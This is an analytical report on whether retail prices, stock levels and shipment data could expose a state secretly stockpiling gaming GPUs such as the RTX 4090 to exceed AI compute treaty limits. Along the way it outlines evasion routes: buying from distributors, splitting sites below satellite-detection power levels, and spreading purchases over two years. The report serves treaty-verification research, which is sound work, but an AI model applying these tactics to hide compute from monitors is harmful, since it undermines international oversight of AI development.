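# Retail price spikes and shortages as signals of bulk gaming GPU accumulation

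## What is a gaming GPU stockpile, and what can an outsider see of the market?

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Chip designers developed GPUs to draw the images in video games, but training and running an AI model takes much the same arithmetic, and AI researchers have relied on GPUs since the early 2010s. Nvidia, the leading designer, sells data-centre chips such as the H100 for AI and gaming GPUs such as the RTX 4090 for consumers. Gaming GPUs are graphics cards that shops sell for playing games, but they can also run AI software.

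In the past few years, several groups have drafted international agreements that would limit the computing power a state may use for AI. Most of these drafts depend on counting and monitoring data-centre chips, so a state that signed one and meant to cheat could buy gaming GPUs through ordinary traders and hide them. Because gaming GPUs are sold in an open consumer market, where sellers post their prices and shortages make the news, a price spike or shortage might reveal the buildup. A cryptocurrency boom or a late shipment could equally cause either one. How much an outsider could learn depends on the size of the stockpile and how much of the trade is publicly visible.

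### From one card to an H100-equivalent

For AI work, the most important properties of a card are how fast it multiplies numbers and how much memory it has. A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, must be stored in memory close to the chip. If they do not fit on one card, an engineer must split the model across several, and the cards then spend part of their time exchanging data. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, according to Nvidia's product page *GeForce RTX 4090* (2022), and the H100 has 80 GB, according to Nvidia's H100 datasheet.

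Speed needs more care, because makers quote it in several ways. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore has the same TPP. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, still uses a TPP of 21,000 as a threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, gives the formula as TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS are trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the 2 counts the two operations in each step.

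TPP is calculated from non-sparse speed, which is lower than the speed Nvidia advertises for the RTX 4090. The advertised figure, 1,321 trillion AI operations per second, assumes the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. Without that assumption, the speed is about 660.8 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* multiplies 660.8 by 8 to get a TPP of 5,286. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,824. Scher and colleagues use that value as their unit, one H100-equivalent.

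One RTX 4090 is then 0.334 of an H100-equivalent, so three cards equal about one H100. Three cards also come close to the H100 in memory, with 72 GB against 80 GB, and in memory bandwidth, with about 3.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets* gives the bandwidth of each card as 1,008 GB per second. But the three cards lack a fast connection to each other, because the RTX 4090 has only the ordinary slot that connects it to a PC, while the H100 has dedicated high-speed links for joining chips into a cluster. The three cards also use more power, 1,350 watts at full load against 700.

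### What 30,000 cards amount to

A stockpile of 30,000 RTX 4090s, a round figure for "tens of thousands", has the same TPP as about 10,000 H100s (30,000 × 5,286 ÷ 15,824). At the launch price of $1,599, the cards would cost about $48 million. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost about $310 million. The gaming cards are therefore cheaper, at least before the buyer pays for computers to hold them and for any price rise that the buying itself causes.

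At 450 watts each, 30,000 RTX 4090s draw 13.5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, of which the bare chips account for 7. With the same proportion of extra power for cooling and other equipment, a building housing the RTX 4090s would draw about 19 megawatts. That overhead is a guess, and an operator could reduce the total by running the cards below full power. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for reliable satellite detection of a data centre at 10 megawatts, so a state that put all 30,000 cards in one building would run a real risk of discovery. Ten sites of 3,000 cards, at roughly 2 megawatts each, would be much harder to find.

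Koopmanschap and Barten also collect the thresholds that treaty proposals use. Some limit training compute, the total arithmetic used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Others limit how fast a cluster or a model may run, measured in FLOP per second. The table compares the stockpile with these thresholds, including those from *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

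| Proposal | Speed or cluster size | 30,000 RTX 4090s against it | Ban on training runs above | Time the stockpile needs to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents (declare and monitor) | about 626 times over | 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | – | 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (licence); 10¹⁹ (ban) | about 100 times over; level with it | 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 years |
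| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (report); 10²⁰ (ban) | about 10 times over; a tenth of it | 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 years |

The speeds are calculated for 16-bit numbers, which gives the stockpile 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The times are calculated with the method Scher and colleagues use for H100s, which assumes 8-bit numbers and chips achieving half their rated speed. They call 50 percent realistic but optimistic, and it is surely too high for cards without fast links. At 10 percent, the stockpile would need about six days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 58 days to reach 10²⁵ and 16 years to reach 10²⁷.

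Two rows need qualification. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict limit for Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents the number more loosely, as one that regulatory proposals often cite and that would trigger closer scrutiny. Aguirre's speed levels apply to a model as it runs, which Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure* states explicitly for the 10²⁰ cap, so a warehouse of idle cards would not breach that cap.

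Whether 30,000 gaming GPUs matter depends heavily on the treaty. Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, the stockpile is too slow to be worth hiding. Under the Scher draft, it is hundreds of times the permitted size and could pass the training limit within a week, even at poor efficiency. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The stockpile could do that much arithmetic in three and a half days at 50 percent efficiency, or two and a half weeks at 10 percent.

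### Why an agreement may leave gaming GPUs out

Regulators tend to sort chips by purpose as well as speed. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, US officials writing the October 2023 export rule probably wanted to lower the threshold for total processing performance (TPP) from 4,800 to 1,600 to catch weaker data-centre chips. Lowering it for all chips would also have covered consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. The rule therefore depends on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. If not, the controls start only at 4,800 and are lighter. The RTX 4090, at 5,286, is just above that threshold. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter needed an expedited licence to send one to China but no licence to send one to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam.

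Scher and colleagues use a broader definition of AI chips, which "may also include hardware that was not originally designed for AI uses". Any set of chips in one place falls under monitoring once it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory. Forty-eight RTX 4090s would cross the first threshold and 54 the second (arithmetic), so the stockpile is clearly illegal on paper.

A stockpile of gaming GPUs would be hard to notice. Under their draft, governments would make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of chips above one H100-equivalent, but an RTX 4090 is only a third of that. To monitor production, they suggest starting with high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in data-centre chips, but gaming cards do not use it. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

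Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs from the start and leave it to further research whether such cards could produce a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only the use of thousands of high-end AI chips, though they want states to rule out large, decentralised collections of them. The usual argument for controlling computing power, which appears in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), is that large-scale AI needs big clusters that are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. This argument barely covers hardware sold at retail.

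### How a card reaches its buyer

Nvidia designs the chips and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. It sells chips to board makers such as Asus, MSI and Gigabyte, which mount them on circuit boards with memory and a cooler. Nvidia also sells some finished cards under its own name, called Founders Editions. Board makers sell their cards to distributors, the wholesalers that serve a country or region, and distributors supply shops and the companies that assemble PCs. Shops sell cards to gamers and to resellers, who offer them again at higher prices. Owners may sell their cards second-hand years later.

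An outsider can see very little of the first half of that route. Nvidia reports quarterly revenue for broad product groups, but not how many RTX 4090s it sold or who bought them. Taiwanese stock-market rules require companies such as Asus, MSI and Gigabyte to publish monthly revenue, but those totals combine graphics cards with laptops, motherboards and servers. Customs statistics use tariff codes that also group the cards with other computer equipment. The prices that board makers charge distributors, and that distributors charge shops, are not published.

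An outsider can see retail prices but mostly not quantities. Retailers' websites show whether a card is in stock, but only a few retailers, such as Mindfactory in Germany, have also shown how many units they sold.

A state can buy gaming GPUs without going through retail shops. If a front company takes 5,000 cards from a distributor, no shop records a sale. The first public sign would be smaller deliveries to shops some weeks later, which would look to an outsider like a production shortfall. If hundreds of helpers each bought one card instead, the purchases would show up as retail sales at normal prices, and nobody could tell them from sales to gamers.

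### Prices that sellers ask and prices that buyers pay

Price trackers are the easiest source to use. PCPartPicker in the United States and Geizhals and idealo in Europe gather the prices that shops post, and Keepa and CamelCamelCamel chart a product's price history on Amazon. Most are free, and their data go back years. However, they record asking prices. When a shop sells out, its price either disappears from the chart or stays there although nobody can buy at that price, and the remaining offers often come from third parties at a large markup.

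The list price, the maker's suggested retail price, is an even worse guide during a shortage because it can stay the same while buyers pay far more. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) studied four Nvidia cards between June and September 2021, when shops had almost always been out of stock since the cards' launch. The RTX 3080 launched at a list price of $699, but buyers on StockX, a resale exchange, paid $1,661 on average, or 238 percent of list. The other three cards sold there for averages of 154 to 257 percent of list.

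Wilson chose StockX over eBay because StockX handles only unused cards and takes custody of each one before sending it on. Its buyers and sellers also post bids and offers for the same standard item, whereas eBay has many separate auctions. However, StockX shows daily averages only for the last three months, so an analyst who wants a longer daily series has to save the data as it appears. Only the Founders Editions traded every day. Cards from other board makers typically went some days without a sale, and a daily price can't show a modest change in demand when there are no sales behind it.

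eBay does let visitors look up what recent buyers paid, and a patient person can build a history from that. The blogger behind *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) did so by scraping sold prices in 2021 and 2022, with a gap in between. (The Merge was the change that ended the mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum on graphics cards.) The blogger smoothed part of the data over ten days, and still found a small rise in prices just before the event that had no clear cause. Thin trading was one suggestion. An uptick of that kind is what somebody hunting for a hidden buyer might seize on.

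The obvious sources for China are Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace for independent sellers; JD.com, which sells from its own warehouses and also hosts other merchants; and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand platform. All of them mainly show asking prices. Sellers of scarce goods sometimes post a placeholder price and agree on the real one in a private chat, and coupons can bring the final price below the posted one. Sales counts on listings are rounded, and merchants have been known to inflate them with fake orders. Foreign analysts also face login requirements and blocks on automated data collection.

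Asking prices also tend to overstate what buyers pay, because overpriced cards stay listed longer. Suppose that each week two sellers list a card at $1,800 and sell within a day, while a third asks $2,500, waits four weeks and gives up. On an average day, about four of the $2,500 listings are up and fewer than one of the $1,800 listings. The average asking price is then about $2,450, although every card sold went for $1,800. A jump in asking prices without a matching jump in completed sales may only mean that sellers have become more hopeful.

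### Counts of cards

The standard public source for quantities is Jon Peddie Research, an American firm that estimates worldwide shipments of add-in boards (graphics cards sold separately from a PC) every quarter. It also tracks the attach rate, the number of add-in boards shipped as a share of PCs shipped in the same period. A jump in that rate may mean that cards are going somewhere other than into new computers, although gamers upgrading old machines produce the same jump. The free summaries arrive weeks after a quarter ends and do not break the total down by card model and country. The figures also measure shipments from the makers, so they include a board that ends up in a state warehouse just like one that a gamer buys. Diversion on its own would therefore look like healthy sales.

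The Steam hardware survey is too imprecise to detect the diversion of 30,000 gaming GPUs. Each month Valve, the company that runs the Steam game store, invites a sample of users to share what hardware they have, and publishes the percentage with each graphics card. In principle, an analyst could use this to estimate how many RTX 4090s gamers own, subtract that from the number shipped, and treat the remainder as cards diverted to mining or AI. But participation is voluntary, Valve doesn't publish unit counts, and the share of Chinese-language users in the sample has swung by more than twenty percentage points from one month to the next. Steam has well over 100 million monthly users, so 30,000 missing cards would come to less than 0.03 percentage points.

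## How large must a purchase be before prices move?

The Steam survey covers the cards that gamers already own. Prices depend on the much smaller number of cards on sale in a given month or quarter, so a purchase too small to show up in the survey might still move them. Economists have a simple approximation for the size of the price change, based on the size of the purchase relative to normal sales and two elasticities, which describe how strongly buyers and sellers react when the price changes.

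### The price-impact formula

Suppose shops normally sell Q cards in a quarter, and a new buyer buys B cards regardless of price. If nothing else changed, B ordinary customers would go without. Some of them offer more, and the price rises by a fraction p.

Ordinary customers now buy fewer cards. If their demand elasticity is ε, a one percent price rise cuts their purchases by ε percent, so they take Q × (1 − εp). Sellers, meanwhile, find more cards. With a supply elasticity of η, a one percent price rise brings out η percent more, so Q × (1 + ηp) cards are for sale. The price settles where the cards for sale equal the cards that all buyers take:

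Q(1 + ηp) = Q(1 − εp) + B

Dividing by Q, and writing Δ for B ÷ Q, the purchase as a share of normal sales, gives:

p = Δ ÷ (ε + η)

The section *3.2 Supply and Demand Changes* in an open textbook gives the same result for a small rise in demand. If the elasticities of supply and demand add up to 2, a buyer who takes 10 percent of a quarter's sales raises the price by about 5 percent.

The textbook gives the same expression for a change in supply, so a hidden purchase of 15 percent of normal sales raises the price as much as a late shipment that leaves the market 15 percent short. Sales counts could distinguish the two, because total sales hold steady or rise when a new buyer arrives and drop when deliveries fall short. But nobody publishes regular sales counts for a single card model. If the hidden buyer takes the cards from a distributor, shop sales also fall in both cases.

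The approximation works only for small changes. With a fixed supply and a constant demand elasticity, the exact price is (1 − Δ)^(−1/ε) times the old one. For ε = 1, a purchase of 15 percent of sales raises the price by 18 percent, so the approximation's 15 percent is close enough. A purchase of 75 percent raises the price by 300 percent, while the approximation gives 75 percent.

### How strongly do buyers and sellers react?

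Sellers can barely increase supply in the short run. AI Impacts (2023), a research project on the future of AI, estimates that manufacturing a GPU takes about three months. Building a new chip plant takes three to five years and costs $10–20 billion. If a price rise in October persuaded Nvidia to order more of one model, the cards would reach shops in January at the earliest, and only if TSMC had room on its production lines and board makers could get the memory. Memory was scarce in 2026 because AI data centres were taking a growing share of the factories' output, according to the analyst Jon Peddie (2026) in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*.

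The extra money from higher street prices may not reach the companies that decide how many cards to make. In the 2021 shortage it went to distributors, shops and speculators, not to Nvidia or AMD, as Peddie pointed out at the time in *Crypto-mining’s half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*. But the number of existing cards for sale can grow quickly, because distributors release stock and owners sell cards they would otherwise have kept. So the supply elasticity of a single model over one quarter is low, though probably not zero.

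How far a bulk purchase raises the price depends partly on how much buyers differ in what they would pay. If 200,000 cards are available and buyers are ranked from those who would pay most to those who would pay least, the price is about what the 200,000th buyer would pay. A hidden buyer who takes 30,000 cards leaves 170,000, and the price rises to about what the 170,000th buyer would pay. If the buyers between those two ranks value the card almost equally, the price hardly moves.

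Wilson's model of the 2021 market is an extreme case. For the cards best suited to mining, the marginal buyer is a miner, and the price equals what a miner expects to earn from the card: its mining speed, times the payout per unit of speed, times the price of Ethereum, times the months of use. The number of cards doesn't appear in the equation. If the model is right, a state that bought mining cards in 2021 would have displaced miners and left the price about the same, at least until so many miners had left that gamers were setting the price again.

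There seems to be no published elasticity for graphics cards. The closest estimates are for PCs. In *Estimating Demand Elasticities in a Differentiated Product Industry*, a Boston Fed working paper, Stavins found that elasticities differ between PC models and over time, and that new models face more elastic demand. In *Technological Stagnation or Rising Market Power?*, Takahashi, Takayama and Toyama (2025) estimated PC demand from Japanese shop sales between 2006 and 2015. Their chart shows average markups of roughly 40 to 80 percent of the price. A profit-maximising firm with only one product would choose such markups if its demand elasticity were between 1.25 and 2.5 (one divided by the markup). PC makers sell many models and keep some of the customers who switch between them, so the elasticity for any single model should be higher.

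Demand for a top graphics card may instead be less sensitive to price than demand for a typical PC. Peddie expects some enthusiasts to keep buying high-performance products whatever they cost, while mainstream customers upgrade only when the improvement justifies the price. The calculations below assume a demand elasticity between 0.5 and 2 and a supply elasticity between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0.5 and 3.

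The launch of a cryptocurrency called Pearl in about March 2026 gives a partial check on the supply side. Its miners began renting GPUs on vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out cards by the hour. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a preprint, reports that after the launch, on average, the rental price of cheaper cards rose 38 percent and the share of them in use rose from 57 to 94 percent. That is a 65 percent increase in cards in use, and dividing it by the 38 percent price increase gives a supply elasticity of about 1.7.

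But that market started with over 40 percent of its cards idle. By mid-May, 77 percent of the RTX 3090s were in use. Then new mining software came out, and within two weeks the figure passed 95 percent while the median price rose 90 percent. Those figures imply a supply elasticity of only about 0.26. Other demand for GPUs may also have grown, as the preprint acknowledges, but that matters little here, because any surge in demand would show how much more the owners could supply. A shop with a few weeks of stock probably resembles the late-May market more than the March one. The episode was also much larger than the stockpile in question, since Pearl's whole network amounted to about 320,000 RTX 3090s.

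### Thirty thousand cards, four ways

The latest worldwide count is 11.2 million add-in boards shipped in the third quarter of 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). Counts by model or country were not available, so the table uses assumed figures of 200,000 cards sold worldwide per quarter for a top model, a little under 2 percent of all boards, and a fifth of those cards for one large country. The price rises are calculated with the formula.

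| Market | Normal sales | 30,000 cards as a share | Price rise if elasticities sum to 3 | Sum of 1 | Sum of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All add-in boards, one quarter | 11.2 million | 0.27% | 0.09% | 0.27% | 0.5% |
| One top model, worldwide, one quarter | 200,000 (assumed) | 15% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| The same model in one country, one quarter | 40,000 (assumed) | 75% | 25% | 75% | 150% |
| One top model, worldwide, eight quarters | 1.6 million (assumed) | 1.9% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
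| The same model in one country, eight quarters | 320,000 (assumed) | 9.4% | 3.1% | 9.4% | 19% |

The purchase is too small to detect in market-wide prices or shipments. *Global add-in board market* (Peddie 2025) reports 12.0 million boards worth $8.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $730 per board. A price change of half a percent would be less than $4. Third-quarter shipments have grown by 13.6 percent on average over the past ten years, but in 2026 they fell by 9.9 percent. That works out to about 2.9 million boards below the usual pattern, nearly a hundred times the size of the purchase.

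Estimates of quarterly shipments can differ by more than the size of the purchase. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* reports 12.5 million boards for the second quarter of 2026, which implies about 11.4 million for the first. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*, which uses the same firm's data, gives a half-year total that implies 11.8 million for the first quarter, a difference of over 400,000 boards.

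A bulk purchase should be compared with sales of the model being bought rather than the whole market, because someone shopping for a $200 card doesn't compete with a buyer of RTX 4090s. Peddie (2018) noted in *Crypto-Mining's Impact on PC Sales* that prices soared only for high-end and midrange boards during the first mining boom. If the same 30,000 cards are all one top model, they raise its price by 5 to 30 percent, or $80 to $480 on a list price of $1,599. The range depends on the model's assumed sales, and would be 10 to 60 percent at 100,000 cards a quarter and 2.5 to 15 percent at 400,000.

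The figures for one country in one quarter are well outside the range where the formula works. The calculation also leaves out imports from other countries. If the price in one country rose 75 percent above the price in neighboring countries, traders would import cards until the gap was roughly the cost of shipping and tax, and the price increase would spread across the world market. A local price spike of this size can last only where something blocks imports, as US export rules partly did for the RTX 4090 in China from late 2023.

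How long a purchase takes matters about as much as where it is made. Spread over eight quarters, the purchase comes to 3,750 cards a quarter, and the worldwide price of the top model rises by less than 4 percent even with the least responsive buyers and sellers. The formula ignores two effects. The real increase could be smaller because two years is long enough for a maker to notice strong sales and order more chips. But customers who miss out in one quarter often come back in the next, so part of each quarter's shortage carries over and could push prices higher.

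Suppose an outside observer notices a price rise only when it reaches 10 percent. By the same formula, a purchase must then be 5 to 30 percent of the period's sales to be noticed. For all add-in boards, that is 560,000 to 3.4 million cards in a quarter, a range that includes the roughly 700,000 that Peddie estimates went to miners and speculators in early 2021. For one top model, it is 10,000 to 60,000 cards worldwide, or 2,000 to 12,000 in a country cut off from imports. A covert buildup of 30,000 cards is near the middle of the worldwide range for a top model, so whether the observer would notice it depends on an elasticity that nobody seems to have measured.

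The formula fails when customers panic, because it assumes that they buy less when prices rise. In the second quarter of 2026, sales of high-end boards rose along with their prices. Peddie's theory is that people rushed to buy before prices, which the war in Iran was already driving up, went any higher. If news of a shortage brought forward purchases worth another 10 percent of sales, the 15 percent shock to the top model would become 25 percent, and the price would rise by 8 to 50 percent (arithmetic). Panic buying can therefore make a hidden purchase easier to see, but it can also push up prices after a rumour when there is no hidden buyer. The sales it brings forward leave a dip later, which Peddie gives as one reason for the fall in the third quarter.

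### Why shops can run out before prices rise

The formula describes a market where the price moves freely until supply matches demand. Many shops instead keep selling at or near the list price during a shortage, perhaps because they don't want to anger regular customers, and the cards go to whoever gets there first.

Suppose a shop normally receives 950 cards a week and sells them all, until a hidden buyer takes cards from the distributor and deliveries drop to 850. In the first week, the shelf is empty for only the last few hours of opening time. But if everyone who misses out returns the next week along with the usual 950 customers, the queue grows and the cards run out sooner each week. By the tenth week, a delivery lasts just over three days, even though the shop has not changed its price.

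Prices move on the resale market, while list prices tend to stay put. In 2021, while Wilson's RTX 3080s were selling on StockX for more than twice their list price, the American electronics chain Best Buy made customers come to the store for a card and limited them to one each. Listings on eBay were almost always at about double the retail price, according to Peddie. When mining collapsed in 2022, Nvidia also left its suggested prices alone, while resale prices fell to half their level of the preceding months, TechCentral reported.

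Because list prices move so little, it is useful to count the cards in stock as well, and some reviewers already do. Gamers Nexus, an American hardware review outlet, found 135 current-generation listings in stock in one June survey and 171 in the next, and the average price fell for nearly every card. The exception was the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming GPU, which rose in average price and was the only card that shoppers couldn't find at list price. Gamers Nexus attributes this to Nvidia's lack of competition at the high end. The RTX 5090 is also the card an AI buyer would most want, but since it may be scarce and overpriced in ordinary times too, a shortage of it is weaker evidence of bulk buying than a shortage of any other card.

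### What retail readings don't cover

Shop prices and stock are most useful for detecting sudden, large purchases of new cards in the country the analyst is monitoring. Other purchases affect them late, slightly or not at all.

Cards bought from a distributor appear in retail data only as smaller deliveries to stores, and the attach rate, the ratio of graphics boards to desktop PCs sold, does little to trace them. It was 89 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 63 percent a year earlier. On sales of about 14 million desktop PCs, that 26-point rise works out to about 3.6 million boards. Tom's Hardware interprets the high rate as a sign that most boards went to gamers buying at retail. *Tržní podíly GPU*, on the Czech site Cnews.cz, suggests that many may have gone into AI workstations and servers, but notes that the figures can't settle the question. An additional 30,000 boards would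 raise the attach rate by only 0.2 points.

Slow purchases cause a different problem because they become part of the normal sales against which an analyst judges a price rise. If a buyer takes the same number of cards every month for two years, the analyst would see a jump only when the buying started, and in the eight-quarter example that jump is at most a few percent.

If a bulk purchase abroad affects prices at all, it does so in the country of sale, so an analyst who tracks American and European shops sees little sign of it. Tracking shops in more countries helps less than one might expect, because traders move cards to wherever prices are highest, which spreads the effect of any one purchase thinly across the market.

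Second-hand purchases don't appear in shop data, and in a glut they may leave no trace on the resale market either. In June 2022 Fortune (2022) reported that miners might be dumping their surplus GPUs second-hand, while the head of Corsair, a maker of PC parts, expected new cards to sell below list price within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* puts miners' purchases over the previous year and a half at about 14 million GPUs. A purchase of 30,000 is 0.2 percent of that and would at most have slowed the fall in prices slightly. To notice the effect, an analyst would have to know how fast prices would have fallen without it.

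## What did the mining booms do to graphics card prices?

Cryptocurrency miners are the largest group to have bought gaming GPUs in bulk for something other than games. They emptied shops around the world in 2017–2018 and again in 2020–2022, so the two booms are the best available evidence of how bulk buying by non-gamers affects prices. Miners bought far more than 30,000 cards, and most of them did so openly, but the highest estimates of how many they bought are several times the lowest, and even Nvidia could only guess.

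Miners keep the records of a cryptocurrency. On Ethereum, they competed to add each new block of transactions by guessing the answer to a puzzle, and the winner received new ether, Ethereum's currency. Each guess is called a hash, and a miner's chance of winning depended on their share of the network's hashes. Bitcoin miners also started on GPUs but later moved to chips that only mine Bitcoin. Ethereum's puzzle required constant reading from memory, which suits gaming GPUs because they have fast memory right beside the processor, as Peddie explains. Dow (2017), in *Crypto-currency impact on Add-in Boards*, a special report from Peddie's firm, judged that Ethereum did not lend itself to custom chips, although manufacturers later built some.

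Mining pays only while the coins are worth more than the electricity and the cards, so miners' demand for cards follows the price of ether. Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later. In the second boom, it rose from about $240 in mid-2020 to a peak of about $4,000 in May 2021.

### Counting miners' cards from the attach rate

Jon Peddie Research estimates miners' purchases from the attach rate. The firm leaves out workstations and laptops and counts only midrange and high-end boards, because those earn a miner the most. It extends the earlier trend to estimate what the rate would have been without mining, then multiplies any excess by the number of PCs to estimate how many boards went to miners. With invented figures, if 10 million PCs ship and the attach rate is 50 percent when the trend points to 35 percent, the estimate is that miners bought 1.5 million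 of the 5 million boards.

This method works only if miners do not buy PCs. A professional miner plugs several cards into one cheap frame and never buys a complete computer, so each card raises the number of boards without raising the number of PCs. Peddie says this assumption is mostly true. Some amateurs buy a PC to mine on, and the method misses part of their demand. It also cannot identify gamers who mine when they are not playing.

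Computer Graphics World's *JPR on Q4 2017 Add-In Board Market* (2018) reported Jon Peddie Research's estimate that miners bought over three million graphics boards, worth $776 million, in 2017. For the first quarter of 2021, the firm estimated that miners and speculators together bought about 700,000 midrange and high-end boards worth about $500 million. Peddie estimated that this was 25 percent of boards shipped.

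The estimate of the miners' share depends heavily on the trend line, which Peddie doesn't state for 2021. He reports that the attach rate had fallen to 25 percent and then jumped to 50 percent. If a quarter of the boards were excess at that rate, the normal rate must have been 37.5 percent. By the same arithmetic, a normal rate of 45 percent would put the miners' share at 10 percent, and a normal rate of 30 percent would put it at 40 percent. On the same shipments, that is a range of 280,000 to 1.1 million boards. The attach rate fell from 100 percent in the 1980s to about 34 percent in 2014, then reached 70 percent in the first boom, so there was no steady recent trend to extend.

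The attach rate, the ratio of boards to PCs, also rises when PC sales fall, even if nobody buys an extra card. Dow (2021), in *Graphic Add-In Board shipments Lift-off in Q1'2021*, reports that board shipments rose 7.1 percent from the previous quarter while the desktop processor market shrank by 23.1 percent. If processors stand in for PCs, the attach rate rose by 39 percent, and it would have risen by 30 percent even with flat board shipments. Most of the increase therefore came from the fall in desktops. Miners may have caused some of that fall, since gamers who can't find a card may put off buying a PC, but the method doesn't separate that part from the rest.

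Gamers who upgrade old computers also raise the rate. Dow noted in 2017 that players were replacing cards more often than PCs, and the firm treats this as part of the normal trend. That is reasonable when the trend is smooth, but it was far from smooth in early 2021, when a new generation of cards was on sale, people were stuck at home and governments were sending out stimulus money. Dow thought stay-at-home orders had created demand that quarter, but Peddie, writing about the same quarter for the same firm, said any such demand should have been satisfied by then.

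Peddie acknowledges that the method was less precise in 2021 than in 2017 because parts were scarce everywhere. One reader of Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021) thought any model based on past data would do poorly under those conditions, which seems right.

Total shipments were no better as a sign of mining. In the last quarter of 2017, while ether was climbing towards its peak, they fell 4.6 percent, close to the ten-year average fall of 4.4 percent for that quarter. The split between makers was more informative, because miners in the first boom preferred AMD's cards. AMD's unit shipments, counting graphics built into processors, rose 8 percent that quarter while Nvidia's fell 6 percent, according to the firm's figures as reported in Raevenlord's *Where Are My Graphics Cards?*.

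Forecasts did badly too. In mid-December 2017, Dow expected mining demand to taper off that quarter and fall to a low level in 2018, but ether then peaked above $1,400 in January.

### Why the estimates of miners' share disagree

News reports put the miners' share at 25 percent in 2021 and about 10 percent a year later. The second estimate implies far more cards, despite the smaller percentage.

The later figure is based on Bitpro Consulting's estimate that Ethereum miners had spent $15 billion on GPUs in 18 months. According to Cibean, in *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards*, Bitpro buys and refurbishes mining hardware, so it knows the trade but is not a neutral source. Tom's Hardware divided the $15 billion by $1,056, the average price of a desktop graphics card in 2021, and got 14.2 million cards. About 73.55 million desktop cards shipped in those 18 months, so by this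 estimate miners took 19 percent. Laptops contain roughly as many separate graphics chips as desktops, so including them halves the share to about 10 percent.

Peddie's 25 percent is a share of a much smaller total. The 700,000 boards are 25 percent of 2.8 million, which must cover only midrange and high-end boards, because Dow counts 11.8 million boards of all kinds that quarter. Including laptop chips brings the total to around 22 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Increases Market Share as GPU Sales Explode*. The table compares both estimates using the same totals.

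| Estimate | Miners' cards | Compared with | Miners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peddie, first quarter of 2021 | 700,000 | 2.8 million midrange and high-end boards (implied) | 25% |
| The same | 700,000 | 11.8 million boards of all kinds | 6% |
| The same | 700,000 | 22 million, with laptop chips | 3% |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2020 to early 2022 | 14.2 million | 73.55 million boards of all kinds | 19% |
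| The same | 14.2 million | about 147 million, with laptop chips | 10% |

On the same base, the shares are 6 and 19 percent, and the estimates are 700,000 and about 2.4 million cards per quarter. Timing may explain part of this gap, since the first quarter of 2021 came early in the boom. The gap also depends on the price used to convert spending into cards. At $1,358, the average for a high-end card in early 2021, $15 billion buys 11 million cards. At about $714, the value per card in Peddie's own estimate, it buys 21 million. Some of the money also went to specialized mining cards, which Jon Peddie Research does not count.

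PYMNTS's *Crypto Mining Market Pullback Hits Nvidia, Others* cites Bloomberg for a much lower total, more than $3 billion of purchases by miners since the start of 2021, while Tom's Hardware cites Bloomberg for the $15 billion. At $1,056 a card, $3 billion buys 2.8 million cards, or fewer than half a million a quarter, which is closer to Peddie's estimate. One of the two reports may have misreported the number, or they may count different things.

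Gamers often thought all these shares were too low. Several readers of Tom's Hardware argued that miners must have taken more than a tenth of the supply, since cards were nearly impossible to buy. One pointed out that the total includes cheap cards no miner wanted, and guessed that miners took about 90 percent of the midrange and high-end ones. No data supports the 90 percent figure, but the point about cheap cards is sound and applies equally to an AI buyer, who would want only a few card models.

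### What Nvidia knew about its own customers

Miners had little reason to hide what they were doing. When Nvidia changed its software licence in January 2018 to bar gaming GPUs from data centres, it made an exception for cryptocurrency. Even Nvidia, which had far better sales data than any outsider, could not say which cards went to miners.

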